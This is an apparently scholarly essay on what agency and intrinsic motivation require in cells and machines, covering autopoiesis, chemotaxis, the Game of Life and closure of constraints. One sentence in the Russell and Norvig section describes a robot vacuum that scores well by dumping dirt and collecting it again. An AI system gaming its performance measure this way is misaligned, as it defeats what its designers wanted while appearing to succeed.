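# Agency and intrinsic motivation in living systems, and what they would require of a machine

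## What it means to act on one's own behalf

Agency is the capacity to act rather than merely undergo what happens. Philosophers have mostly studied it in human beings, who act on intentions and can usually say what those intentions are. Pacherie (2026) notes in *Agency* that this starting point makes simpler forms of agency hard to describe in positive terms. A smaller group of philosophers, theoretical biologists and computer modellers starts with the single cell. They hold that an organism acts on its own behalf because it produces itself, regulates its interactions with its surroundings, and can fail by its own standard. On their view, a system's motives depend on how it is organized, so whether a machine, however capable, could have motives of its own depends partly on how it is built.

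### A bacterium and a thermostat

*A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010) describes how the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* finds food with only two movements. When its flagella (the filaments that propel it) rotate counter-clockwise, the cell runs in a roughly straight line. When they rotate clockwise, it tumbles and ends up facing a more or less random direction. The cell compares the present concentration of an attractant, such as a sugar, with the concentration a moment ago. It runs while the level is rising and otherwise tumbles. Although it never steers, it drifts towards the attractant over many runs, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis.

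A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value, and switches the heating on or off. It looks goal-directed in much the same way as a bacterium, and the likeness is more than superficial. The bacterium's response to a chemical returns to its earlier level even while the chemical is still present, which keeps the cell sensitive to further change. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, attribute this to integral feedback, a standard engineering technique in which a controller adds up past errors and keeps correcting until no error remains.

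Many people would still say that only the bacterium has a goal of its own. It swims to feed itself, whereas the thermostat keeps the room at twenty degrees for the people in it. Philosophers since Kant have called the first kind of purpose intrinsic, because a thing has it for itself, and the second extrinsic, because the thing has it for its maker or user. Both systems run on feedback, so feedback cannot explain this difference.

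We can better distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat by what happens when the feedback fails. If the thermostat sticks, the room goes cold but the thermostat is undamaged, whereas a bacterium that stops finding food starves and falls apart. The bacterium is a far-from-equilibrium system, meaning one that lasts only as long as matter and energy flow through it. A thermostat needs current to work, but it will stay intact for years without any. This difference can't fully explain what it means to act on one's own behalf, because a candle flame is also far from equilibrium and few people think it has a goal.

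### What the common definitions leave open

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complained in *Defining Agency* (2009) that researchers in robotics and cognitive science used the word "agent" without settling what makes something one. Most of the definitions they reviewed use other terms, such as "sensing", "action" and "goal", that need defining just as much.

The best-known example comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) point out that every computer program meets this definition if any input counts as perceiving and any output as acting. Russell and Norvig would have little objection, since they offer the definition as a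 tool for analysing systems, not for separating agents from non-agents. They remark that one could treat a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would not help anyone understand the calculator.

In their account, an artificial agent's standard of success also comes from its designer, who picks a performance measure that scores states of the environment, not states of the agent. A robot vacuum cleaner scored on the amount of dirt it picks up can do very well by dumping the dirt out and collecting it again. This is a failure for the designer, who chose the wrong measure, but not for the vacuum cleaner.

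Pattie Maes, a pioneer of software agents at MIT, defined an agent in 1994 as a system that "tries to fulfill a set of goals" in a complex, changing environment, as quoted by Barandiaran and colleagues. This definition does not specify what trying means or whose goals they are. In her 1995 wording, which Franklin and Graesser quote, the goals are the designer's, because agents realize the goals or tasks "for which they are designed".

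The definition that Franklin and Graesser propose comes closer to describing action on one's own behalf, because it requires an agent to act over time "in pursuit of its own agenda" and in a way that affects what it later senses. This rules out a payroll program, whose output normally makes no difference to its next input. But they count an agenda as the system's own whether evolution produced it or a designer built it in, and they accept that a thermostat therefore qualifies along with a bacterium. David Poole and Alan Mackworth also list thermostats as agents in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. This breadth does no harm in engineering, but it means that the word "own" in the definition does not distinguish a system's own goals from goals its designer gave it.

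The biologist Stuart Kauffman describes an agent as a system that can act "on its own behalf" in an environment. Barandiaran and colleagues include the phrase in their list of earlier definitions, which is slightly unfair to Kauffman because he goes on to explain it. Kauffman (2003), in *Molecular autonomous agents*, tentatively defines such an agent as a system that reproduces itself and performs at least one thermodynamic work cycle. A work cycle links a process that runs by itself to one that needs driving, and then returns to its starting point. In the Carnot cycle, the cycle of an idealized heat engine, a hot gas expands by itself and drives a piston outwards, and a push on the piston then recompresses the gas.

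Kauffman illustrates this with a hypothetical chemical system in which a short strand of DNA joins two half-length pieces into a copy of itself. The breakdown of pyrophosphate, an energy-carrying molecule, drives the copying past the point where it would otherwise stop, and energy from light then rebuilds the pyrophosphate. Feedback between the two reactions makes them alternate. The system runs only if it starts away from equilibrium, with a surplus of half-length pieces and light.

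These are real physical criteria, and a thermostat fails them, but they may not capture what it means to act on one's own behalf. A mule cannot reproduce, yet it surely acts for itself, though the definition may still apply to its cells, which divide. A more serious problem is that Kauffman concedes he gets from physical fact to value by definition. He suspects that he has found the minimum physical conditions under which it becomes natural to talk of doing and value, but he gives no argument that would persuade someone who doubts that the DNA mixture has anything at stake. Barandiaran and colleagues add that chemical models of this kind concentrate on building an individual and leave out how that individual deals with its environment.

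### Three conditions and a definition

Barandiaran and colleagues start from a description that they expect nobody to dispute. Agency involves at least "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in some environment. They draw three requirements from it:

- **Individuality.** The system itself, not an observer, draws the line between it and its environment.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** System and environment influence each other continuously, a relation known as coupling. An agent alters the conditions of that coupling in a way that the environment typically does not.
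- **Normativity.** The interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but a cell can fail to recover from a shock.

This list helps sort cases but does not explain why the three features should occur together. To explain that, the paper offers what it calls a generative definition, which names a kind of organization from which all three follow. In its short form, the definition says that an agent is an autonomous organization that can adaptively regulate its coupling with the environment "according to the norms established by its own viability conditions".

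An autonomous organization is a network of processes that depend on one another, each of which would run down if cut off from the rest. (In Russell and Norvig's textbook, "autonomy" instead means relying on what the system has itself perceived rather than on its designer's prior knowledge.) Regulation is adaptive when the change it makes helps to keep some of those processes going. Viability is the range of states within which the system continues to exist as that system. On this account, the system's norms follow from its need to keep doing certain things in order to last, and those are the things it ought to do.

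The authors hold that living systems that must regulate their interactions to survive are agents, but that an agent need not be alive. Their definition does not mention cells or carbon chemistry, and its interdependent processes could be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity, or social habits. It allows for machines, but not those that merely meet a standard set from outside, which the authors say should not serve as models of agency.

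### Five test cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the conditions to five cases, with the following verdicts.

| System | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No: the container sets its limits | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes: it produces and maintains itself, membrane included | No: the cell's organization does not bring the flow about | Yes, if the flow benefits the cell | No |
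| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes: the body produces and maintains its organization | Yes: the body supplies the energy and the movement | No: the movements answer to no norm of the person's own | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes: it produces and repairs itself | No: the mother drives the exchange | Yes: warmth keeps its temperature within viable limits | No |
| Bacterium in metabolism-dependent chemotaxis | Yes: it produces and maintains itself, membrane included | Yes: it supplies the energy and the movement | Yes: the regulation is internal and tied to self-maintenance | Yes |

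The kitten and the cell in osmosis show that something can go well for a system, by its own standard, without the system bringing it about. The tremor shows the reverse, since the activity comes from the person but no standard of the person's own requires it. No case fails on individuality alone, and in the authors' view none could, because the other two conditions can only be true of an individual.

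Some of the verdicts in the table are less secure than they look. The verdict on the kitten holds only if it is entirely passive, since a kitten that cried until its mother came would be altering the coupling. The tremor passes the asymmetry condition because the body powers the movement, yet elsewhere in the paper the authors deny that an agent's activity can come from an isolated internal mechanism, and a tremor looks very much like one. The table makes the definition clearer but does little to test it, because the authors drew their conditions from ordinary intuitions about action and then checked them against cases on which most people's intuitions agree. They call the definition a proposal, open to revision as models and experiments come in.

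A thermostat, which is not in the table, fails on individuality because an engineer decides whether it includes the boiler or the wiring. It might pass some version of the asymmetry condition, since it switches the heating. It fails on normativity because its standard of success is a temperature that someone else set.

Whether the bacterium counts as acting on its own behalf depends on the qualifier "metabolism-dependent". For decades most biologists thought that *E. coli* swam in a metabolism-independent way. On this view, metabolism builds the sensors and motors, but its current state does not affect where the cell goes. The evidence came from Julius Adler, who reported in 1969 that some chemicals the cell consumes fail to attract it, while others attract it although it cannot consume them. A bacterium that swims towards a useless molecule because the molecule excites its sensors is uncomfortably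 like a thermostat that turns off the heating because someone is holding a candle under it.

Later work has complicated Adler's picture. Egbert and colleagues review experiments on another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, in which blocking the metabolism of an attractant eliminates the bacterium's attraction to that substance but not to others. In *E. coli*, other researchers observed movement towards glycerol at concentrations similar to those at which Adler had seen none, and movement towards oxygen depends on the cell's using the oxygen. Egbert and colleagues also simulated a cell that has no dedicated sensors and is more likely to tumble when the concentration of a product of its metabolism is higher. As a result, the cell stays where it is thriving and otherwise moves on. The simulation shows that this mechanism can work, but it doesn't show how common the mechanism is in nature.

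The familiar contrast between bacterium and thermostat is therefore sound for some bacterial behaviour and doubtful for the rest. Barandiaran and colleagues leave the doubtful part open. They ask what to make of behaviour, such as a reflex, that benefits an organism although its mechanism runs independently of the rest of the organism.

### Two meanings of "intrinsic motivation"

"Intrinsic motivation" can mean having motives of one's own rather than serving someone else's. It can also mean wanting to do something for its own sake, as a child at play does. Psychologists generally use it in the second sense.

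Having a motive of one's own does not imply doing something for its own sake, nor does the second imply the first. A bookkeeper who dislikes the work and does it for the salary has her own motive, but she does not keep books for the sake of it. Similarly, if the bacterium has a motive at all, the motive is its own, and it swims as a means to food. The opposite combination may be possible in software. A programmer can reward a learning system for reaching situations it predicts badly, which produces something that resembles curiosity. Whether the system has any motives of its own remains an open question.

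The 2009 definition of agency by Barandiaran and colleagues concerns whose norms a system acts on and does not mention interest or enjoyment. Arguing that a machine is intrinsically motivated because it explores without an outside task therefore does not yet establish that it acts on its own norms. Their account also has difficulty with activities pursued for their own sake, because these may contribute nothing to survival, and the clearest examples of a system's own norms come from survival.

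### Who works on these questions

Three overlapping groups have produced most of this literature. Enactivists, among them Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Di Paolo, hold that minds arise from the activity by which a living body keeps itself going and makes sense of its surroundings. Autonomy theorists, such as Alvaro Moreno, Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Matteo Mossio, are mostly philosophers of biology who ask how a system must be organized for biologists to be justified in attributing functions and purposes to it. Artificial-life researchers build simulated or chemical systems to try out such ideas. Barandiaran and Di Paolo belong to more than one group.

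Barandiaran and colleagues distinguish their position from that of Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, who tie autonomy to metabolism and biological organization. This difference matters for machines, which have no metabolism. Outside these groups, many biologists regard talk of an organism's goals as convenient shorthand for the results of natural selection. The enactivists and the autonomy theorists oppose that view by pointing to how organisms are put together. They argue that a living cell continually makes the parts that make it, a process that Humberto Maturana and Varela named autopoiesis, or self-production, in the 1970s.

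## How a system produces itself

According to the cognitive scientist Randall Beer in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, most scientific definitions of life list either the materials that living things contain or what living things typically do, such as feed, grow, reproduce and evolve. A list of materials rules out in advance any life made of something else, and a list of activities has exceptions such as the mule, which is alive but usually sterile. Maturana and Varela tried to avoid both problems by asking how the parts of a living thing must be related, whatever the parts are.

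Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, distinguish a system's organization from its structure. Its organization is the set of relations that make it the kind of thing it is. Its structure is the particular parts and relations that realize the organization at a given moment. A bacterium's structure keeps changing as it replaces its molecules, but it remains the same living thing as long as its organization persists.

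### The definition, clause by clause

An autopoietic system is a network of processes that make components. By interacting, these components continually regenerate the network that made them, and they also set it apart as a distinct thing in the space where they exist. Beer (2020), in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, calls these two properties self-production and self-individuation.

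In a bacterium, the network consists of chemical reactions that build proteins, nucleic acids, fats and many smaller molecules. It also includes the reactions that break these molecules down, because the definition covers destruction as well as production.

The products must also help produce the system. A cell's DNA specifies its proteins. Some of those proteins are enzymes, which speed up particular reactions, and those reactions supply the material for more proteins and DNA. Maturana and Varela stress that this network exists only while its reactions continue.

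Finally, the network has to make its own boundary. Fats and proteins form the cell's membrane, which keeps the other molecules close enough together to react. Without the membrane, those molecules would drift apart and the reactions that produce it would stop.

### A crystal, a car factory and a flame

A salt crystal has a definite shape and a regular internal order, and it can grow. But its order is in how its parts are arranged, and it takes those parts ready-made from the surrounding solution.

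A car's processes depend on one another. For example, the engine drives the pump that cools the engine. But none of these processes makes pistons or tyres. A factory makes those, and it produces cars rather than more factories. Maturana and Varela call a system allopoietic if it produces something other than itself. If we counted the factory's suppliers, toolmakers and builders as part of it, the whole would make most of its own parts. But an observer would be choosing what to include, whereas a cell's own operation determines what belongs to the cell.

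A candle flame is a harder case. Its heat melts and vaporizes the wax that fuels it, and burning releases reactive fragments of molecules that keep the burning going, so it arguably has a network that regenerates itself. But it doesn't make its own boundary, since the wick, the wax and the surrounding air determine where it burns. Steve Battle uses the example of a chemical explosion to show that a network of reactions can drive itself in a runaway chain without being alive.

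The definition concerns relations rather than materials, so it does not exclude machines. Maturana and Varela call organisms machines and claim that any autopoietic physical system is alive. They see no reason why people could not build such a system. They dismiss as "nonsense" the worry that life would lose its wonder if we could design it.

### The 1974 computer model

*Autopoiesis* (Varela, Maturana and Uribe, 1974) illustrates the idea with a computer simulation of a minimal case. Three kinds of particles occupy a two-dimensional grid: substrate (the raw material), a catalyst, and links.

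1. **Production.** When two substrate particles lie close to the catalyst, they combine into one link. The catalyst comes out unchanged.
2. **Bonding.** Links that meet can join into chains, with each link bonding to at most two others.
3. **Closure.** Now and then a chain curves round the catalyst and its ends join. The closed chain acts as a membrane, which lets substrate through but holds in the catalyst and any free links.
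4. **Decay.** Any link, free or bonded, can fall apart into two substrate particles. When a bonded link decays, it leaves a gap in the membrane.
5. **Repair.** The catalyst has meanwhile been making new links inside. If one of them drifts into the gap and bonds there before the catalyst escapes, the membrane closes again.

A catalyst (K) turns two units of substrate (S) into a link (K + 2S → K + L), and links decay back into substrate (L → 2S). The membrane lasts because the catalyst keeps making links nearby, and the catalyst stays nearby because the membrane holds it in. Something like a cell forms and maintains itself, although neither rule includes a cell.

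The model falls short of the definition in one respect. The simulated network produces its boundary but not the catalyst on which all the production depends, whereas a real cell has to make its own enzymes. The model's catalyst also never decays.

The published description of the program was also incomplete. In 1997 the engineer Barry McMullin set out to rewrite the program and found significant discrepancies between the original algorithm and the results printed alongside it (McMullin 1997). When he and Varela rebuilt the model, they found that it depended critically on a rule that the 1974 paper did not mention (McMullin and Varela 1997). They recovered the rule only by studying unpublished source code for an early version of the program.

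The rule, called chain-based bond inhibition, stops a free link from bonding while it lies beside an intact stretch of chain. This keeps the links inside the membrane loose until the membrane breaks, when they can bond at the break. Without the rule, they tend to bond with one another and get stuck, so few remain free to plug a gap.

For more than twenty years, anyone who programmed the model from the published rules would have had trouble getting the self-repair that made it famous. The rebuilt version works once it includes the extra rule, so the discovery does not refute the model, but it does show that production, bonding and decay alone are not enough to keep this membrane in repair. The extra rule arguably brings the model closer to the definition, since the membrane now affects the process that repairs it. But the programmers put the rule in, and the model does not explain how a chemical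 system would come to have it.

### Two other models of minimal life

Tibor Gánti, a Hungarian chemical engineer, and Robert Rosen, an American theoretical biologist, worked independently of Maturana and Varela. Both of their models address the origin of the catalyst, which is present from the start in the 1974 simulation.

Gánti's chemoton, which he first described in 1971, is a scheme for a very simple cell. It couples a metabolic cycle to a template molecule and a membrane. One turn of the cycle takes in nutrients and ends with two copies of the molecule it began with, so the cycle multiplies its own working parts and needs no permanent catalyst. The cycle also makes an unfinished form of the membrane molecule and building blocks for the template, a chain that can copy itself. Copying the template releases a by-product that the unfinished molecule needs before it can join the membrane.

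As a result, the membrane can grow only as fast as the template copies itself, and the cycle's supply of materials limits how fast the template can copy. When the contents and the membrane have doubled, the chemoton divides in two. Gánti wrote these processes as balanced chemical equations, so readers can check that the materials add up. The general definition of autopoiesis doesn't allow this check.

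The chemoton adds growth, division and a simple form of heredity. Researchers disagree about whether a definition of life needs them. Maturana and Varela treat reproduction as a complication, because a system must exist as a unit before it can reproduce. The mule supports their view for individual organisms, since it is alive but almost always sterile. Gánti's template, which carries the chemoton's heredity, is more useful for explaining how life evolves.

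Rosen began publishing on metabolism-repair systems, or (M,R)-systems, in 1958. He described them with mathematical functions instead of chemical equations. Metabolism is a function f that turns food a into a product b:

f(a) = b

The function f stands for the cell's enzymes. Enzymes wear out, so Rosen added a repair function Φ, which uses the product to make new enzymes:

Φ(b) = f

Whatever carries out the repair will wear out as well. A further function could renew Φ, but then something would have to renew that function, and so on without end. Rosen's solution was to obtain the last step from what the system already contains. Suppose that no two of the possible repair functions would yield the same metabolism when applied to b. Then, given b, the metabolism f is enough to identify Φ, and there is a function β, fixed by b, that leads back from one to the other:

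β(f) = Φ

The regress ends because β needs no maker other than b, a product of metabolism. The system takes in food from outside but produces everything that does the making. Rosen called such a system closed to efficient causation, borrowing Aristotle's term for what brings a thing about.

Rosen's account is more exact than Maturana and Varela's about what a system would need to make all of its own makers, but it is very abstract. Although f mathematically determines Φ, it does not follow that any chemical process builds Φ, and it is hard to say which real chemistries would meet Rosen's condition. (M,R)-systems also lack a boundary, which is half of what autopoiesis requires. Rosen further argued that no computer could fully simulate such a system, but others dispute this.

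### Gliders in the Game of Life

It is hard to test whether the definition of autopoiesis can be applied exactly to real cells, because nobody can list all their reactions. Beer has therefore worked with a much simpler world, beginning with *Autopoiesis and cognition in the game of life* (2004). The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised, is a grid of squares, each either on or off. At each step, an on square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and otherwise goes off. An off square comes on if exactly three of its neighbours are on.

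A glider is a pattern of five switched-on squares that moves diagonally across the grid, advancing one square every four steps. The squares themselves stay in place, and the pattern switches on new ones ahead of it while old ones go off behind. In this respect it resembles a cell, which keeps its organization while its molecules are replaced.

Beer treats the rules of the game as a kind of physics. He defines a process as a three-by-three patch of squares together with what the rules do to the centre square, which may turn on, turn off or stay as it is. One process enables another when its result forms part of the patch that triggers the other at the next step. The off squares immediately around the glider serve as its boundary, and they count as part of it because they help determine what happens next.

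In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) set out the complete network for a glider in any surroundings, with 352 processes and 5,912 links between them. Thirty-two processes depend on others but enable none, and Beer and colleagues regard these as waste that the glider sheds. The other 320 form an operationally closed network, in which every process both depends on and enables others in the network.

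From this network they worked out which surroundings a glider can survive. They considered every possible arrangement of 78 squares, enough to hold a glider and the two layers of surroundings that affect its next step. About 144 quadrillion of these have a glider at the centre, and the glider survives one step in about 183 trillion of them. A glider in randomly chosen surroundings therefore has about one chance in 790 of lasting a single step. The limits on what a glider can survive follow from its organization and from a decision about what counts as destroying it. Modellers usually choose such limits in advance, for example by declaring a simulated cell dead below some concentration.

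In a 2020 article, Beer applied the same analysis to the origin of life. If life begins when autopoiesis begins, one can count how often this happens. Beer filled a grid of 100 by 100 squares at random many times and tracked the gliders. Almost all the gliders present by chance at the start disappeared at the first step, but new ones formed, and over a wide range of starting densities their number peaked after about 60 steps. Beer presents this as a toy model for clarifying ideas, not as evidence about how life on Earth arose.

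The glider plausibly fits the definition, but simpler patterns are less clear. In a 1993 issue of The Observer, a newsletter on autopoiesis, McMullin asked whether the glider, the blinker (a row of three that flips between horizontal and vertical) and the block (a motionless square of four) were autopoietic, and whether the question had a definite answer. In a later issue, the reader Conor Doherty replied that the block was "more like a rock" and not really autopoietic, because it had nothing like a metabolism. Yet *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life* (2021) counts motionless patterns as autopoietic along with moving ones. Gaul (2025), in *Biological Organisation and Viability*, draws a network of processes for the block much as Beer does for the glider.

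Whether a block in the Game of Life produces itself depends on whether keeping a square on counts as producing it. An undisturbed block never changes, and Maturana and Varela exclude crystals partly because crystals are static. But each of the block's four squares would go off if it were alone, so they keep one another on. If one of them is off and the surroundings are empty, the other three turn it back on at the next step, which a rock cannot do.

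Beer and colleagues acknowledge making a similar choice. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization, however briefly. The limits would have been different if they had allowed a glider to survive disruptions from which it recovered immediately, so they concede that the result is partly observer-dependent. Beer also writes that gliders satisfy "an interpretation" of self-production and self-individuation. The definition gives exact answers once someone has chosen an interpretation, but it does not determine which one to choose.

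It is also unclear whether a pattern of on and off squares produces anything. Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis necessarily involves intrinsic instability as well as self-production. The glider is somewhat unstable, since a lone on square goes off at the next step. But the glider takes in no material and uses no energy, and the grid beneath it never wears out.

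### What self-production leaves out

Maturana and Varela introduced autopoiesis partly to get rid of purpose, although later writers have often used it to explain purpose. They write that living systems "are purposeless systems". In their view, a complete account of any machine, living or not, states how its parts are related and how each state leads to the next. Purposes appear only when an observer, who can think of an earlier and a later state together, describes the earlier one as being for the sake of the later.

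An essay by Maturana in the same book illustrates the idea with two teams of thirteen workers. One team has a leader with a full set of plans. In the other, every worker has the same instructions, which contain no plans and no mention of a house, only what to do in a given position relative to the other workers. Both teams end up with a house, but nobody in the second team is trying to build one. Maturana holds that genes and nervous systems work like the second team, and that the house exists only for whoever is watching.

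This is consistent with their claim that an autopoietic system subordinates all its changes to maintaining its own organization, although that sounds like an aim. They mean only that any change that doesn't preserve the organization ends the system, so every change we find in a system that still exists must have preserved it. The same is true of a glider, and few people would say that a glider is trying to survive.

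The argument is effective against the idea that an organism contains a plan of what it will become, which was one of their main targets. It is weaker against the idea that self-production itself gives an organism a purpose, a view that requires no plan and that Varela later came to hold.

As Maturana and Varela formulated it, autopoiesis distinguishes the bacterium from the thermostat only by what each produces. It cannot distinguish their goals, because Maturana and Varela hold that an observer attributes both. They also treat regulation as an engineering notion that describes what an observer sees, not a process in the autopoietic organization. Autopoiesis therefore offers a way to meet Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition, but it does not supply the regulation and norms that their definition also requires.

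Norms are especially hard to derive from self-production because it is all or nothing. A bacterium in rich broth and a bacterium an hour from starvation are equally autopoietic. The difference between lasting and falling apart does not seem to supply a norm either, since a crystal can also last or shatter, and we do not usually think that shattering is bad for the crystal.

Each possible set of surroundings either preserves the glider or destroys it at the next step. An observer could rank the ones that preserve it by how far off its destruction is, but the glider doesn't respond to those differences. Beer and colleagues point out that it cannot even sense the outer layer of squares that helps determine whether it will survive. A starving bacterium that swims towards food does respond to getting closer to death, and Di Paolo later introduced the concept of adaptivity to describe this capacity.

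## How a system marks itself off from its surroundings

A bacterium can respond to its own decline only if something determines which things are part of it and which are part of the surrounding broth. Biologists can draw that boundary wherever it suits them, but the individuality condition requires that the bacterium's own organization determine it.

Many familiar groupings fail this requirement. Barandiaran and colleagues give the example of a workplace made up of a table, a pen, some paper, a computer and a lamp, which are united only by someone's interest in grouping them. A clock's parts interlock, and gravity holds a planetary system together, but they think an observer still decides what belongs to each. They think people usually call robots agents on similar grounds, because a robot's parts move as one body and the whole does something a designer finds useful.

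### Accorded and owned identity

The philosopher Hans Jonas distinguished the identity of artefacts from that of living things in a 1968 essay that Barandiaran and colleagues quote. An artefact's identity is accorded to it by people with shared memories and traditions, who treat it as one thing, whereas a living thing's identity is "owned by, not loaned to its subject".

Barandiaran and colleagues argue that there must be at least one individual that needs no observer to mark it off from its surroundings. If every individual needed an observer, that observer would also have to be an individual, so it would need another observer to mark it off, and so on without end.

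Even if the argument works, it does not show that bacteria are individuals in their own right. A sceptic could accept that human observers are and still hold that bacteria, like clocks, are units only for us. Jonas extends the argument to bacteria by claiming that an observer's identity is just one case of the identity that living systems have. This is plausible, since all the observers we know of are living bodies, but it is an extra premise that the regress does not support.

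A thing can have an identity that doesn't depend on an observer without producing that identity itself. A hydrogen atom is plausibly one thing whether or not anyone is looking, and it does nothing to stay that way. Barandiaran and colleagues mention atomic nuclei as an example of parts that a force holds together, but they object to arbitrary boundaries only for clocks and planetary systems.

A circle might also avoid the regress, with two people each recognizing the other as an individual. This helps only if someone can recognize others without already being an individual, which Jonas would deny. Barandiaran and colleagues concede in a footnote that agents may need other agents to develop. They claim only that a fully formed agent does not need others to mark it off.

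The regress is therefore a reason to look for individuals that don't depend on observers, but it gives no way of recognizing one.

### A network of processes that need one another

The full 2009 definition of agency opens with a clause that is meant to supply the missing criterion. It has three parts:

1. The system is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other in the network and enables at least one other, so that any of them would tend to run down if cut off from the rest.
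2. The system's environment consists of the processes outside the network that can affect it and that it affects.
3. The system depends on certain conditions, which it specifies and which depend in turn on the environment.

A much simplified cell with five processes shows how this works.

| Process | Depends on | Enables |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar delivery | None of the others | Sugar breakdown |
| Sugar breakdown | Sugar delivery, membrane upkeep | Enzyme production, heat loss |
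| Enzyme production | Sugar breakdown | Membrane upkeep |
| Membrane upkeep | Enzyme production | Sugar breakdown |
| Heat loss | Sugar breakdown | None of the others |

Sugar breakdown, enzyme production and membrane upkeep form the network. Breaking down sugar releases the energy to make enzymes, the enzymes build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the molecules that break down sugar close together. The network is operationally closed, like the one Beer and colleagues found in the glider. Sugar delivery and heat loss are not part of the network, because sugar would drift through the broth even if the cell were gone, and none of the other processes depends on heat loss.

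The definition distinguishes affecting a process from enabling it. The cell affects the supply of sugar by using it up, but the supply does not depend on the cell, so sugar delivery belongs to the environment. On a strict reading, the environment includes only processes that influence the system and that the system influences in turn. This would exclude the sun from a plant's environment, since no plant affects the sun, but Barandiaran and colleagues presumably did not intend that.

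The cell depends on conditions such as a minimum concentration of sugar. It specifies this condition in the sense that its enzymes determine which sugars it can use and how much it needs.

Enactivists use the term "precariousness" for the requirement that isolated processes run down. Many ordinary objects lack it. Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, point out that the parts of a rock do not dissolve when the rock breaks, and a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart.

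Taken literally, however, the definition counts unconnected processes as one system. Suppose processes P and Q enable each other, and so do R and T, but nothing connects the two pairs. Each of the four processes depends on another in the set and enables another, so all four count as one system. By the same reasoning, two bacteria on opposite sides of the world would be a single individual.

We can fix this by requiring that every process be reachable from every other by following the links from each process to those it enables. In the cell, these links lead from sugar breakdown to enzyme production, then to membrane upkeep, and back to sugar breakdown. No path leads from P to R, so P and Q form one system and R and T another. We should also take the largest group that meets the requirement, because otherwise a small loop inside a cell could count as an individual.

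Mathematicians call these largest groups strongly connected components. Any finite network divides into them in exactly one way, and a process that lies on no loop forms a component by itself. The list of processes and their dependencies therefore determines where the boundary falls, but someone still has to decide which processes to list and how strong an influence must be to count as dependence.

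Even with this fix, the criterion seems too broad. A running car engine meets it, because the engine and its cooling pump each need the other to keep going. So does a candle flame, which vaporizes its own fuel.

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) make the related argument that accounts identifying agency with goal-directedness or self-stabilization are too permissive, because a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They count the 2009 definition among these accounts, which is partly unfair because Barandiaran and colleagues also require an agent to regulate its coupling with its environment by its own norms. But that requirement does not help with individuality, which the definition's opening clause is supposed to settle by itself.

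### Closure of constraints

A running engine meets the definition because the definition covers processes and mostly leaves out the structures that channel them. The engine sustains its own combustion for a while, but it does not make its cylinders. Montévil and Mossio base their account on this difference between a process and the structures that constrain it.

A constraint, in their sense, changes how a process goes but is not changed by it while the process lasts. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction and is unchanged at the end. Blood vessels carry oxygen, which would otherwise only diffuse, close to every cell, and they keep their shape while it travels from the lungs to the tissues.

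Whether something is a constraint depends on the timescale. An enzyme changes during a reaction, as it binds to the molecules it acts on, and it decays over a longer period. It counts as a constraint only on the scale of the whole reaction, by the end of which it has returned to its original state but has not yet decayed. Similarly, blood vessels act as a constraint on the scale of a single circulation of the blood, because they grow and change over much longer periods.

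Constraints channel matter and energy without supplying any. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, although it pushes the blood. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which turns energy into the movement of blood and is much the same after a beat as before. The energy comes from chemical stores in the heart muscle, and the beat uses these up.

Constraints wear out, so something has to replace or repair them. One constraint depends on another when the second acts on a process that produces a feature the first needs to function. An enzyme, for example, depends on ribosomes, which assemble proteins, and on messenger RNA, which specifies the order of the enzyme's amino acids. The ribosomes and the RNA are also constraints, since they guide the assembly without being used up. A ramp constrains a ball that rolls down it, but the rolling doesn't produce or maintain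 the ramp.

A set of constraints is closed when each member depends directly on at least one other member and helps, directly or indirectly, to produce at least one other. Montévil and Mossio illustrate this with five constraints, C1 to C5. C1 depends on others but produces none, while C5 helps to produce another but depends on none. C2, C3 and C4 do both, in a ring where each helps to produce the next. These three make up the system, and C1 and C5 belong to its surroundings.

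A ring of constraints that maintain one another has to combine different timescales. Suppose one constraint acts over a second, another over a minute and a third over an hour. If the hour-long constraint maintains the minute-long one, which maintains the second-long one, then the second-long one must maintain the hour-long one to complete the ring. Some constraints therefore depend on something slower than themselves, and at least one depends on something faster. Montévil and Mossio give alkaline phosphatase as an example of dependence on something faster, because the cell makes this enzyme faster than the enzyme mineralizes bone.

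The account correctly excludes the engine, because its pistons and cylinders come from a factory. It also excludes the water cycle, in which clouds become rain, rain feeds rivers, and seawater evaporates into clouds again. Montévil and Mossio argue that clouds, rain and rivers are stages in a cycle of transformations and do not constrain one another. The sun and the ground do shape the cycle, but they are not its products. Corti (2022), in *The 'Is' and the 'Ought' of the Animal Organism*, summarizes the resulting view of an organism as a system whose constraints form a closed set while matter and energy flow through it.

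Montévil and Mossio try to prevent separate systems from counting as one by adding that a closed set must not be divisible into two closed sets. This rule separates two unconnected loops but can fail when a constraint links them. For example, a woodpecker might dig a hole in a tree that an owl later needs for shelter. Each bird's constraints form a loop, and the hole links the two. The set can't be divided into two closed sets because the hole supports nothing in the woodpecker's loop and depends on nothing in the owl's. The rule therefore counts the birds as one system, although the owl does nothing for the woodpecker. Requiring every constraint to depend, directly or indirectly, on every other would correctly exclude this combined set, and it fits their description of closure as mutual dependence.

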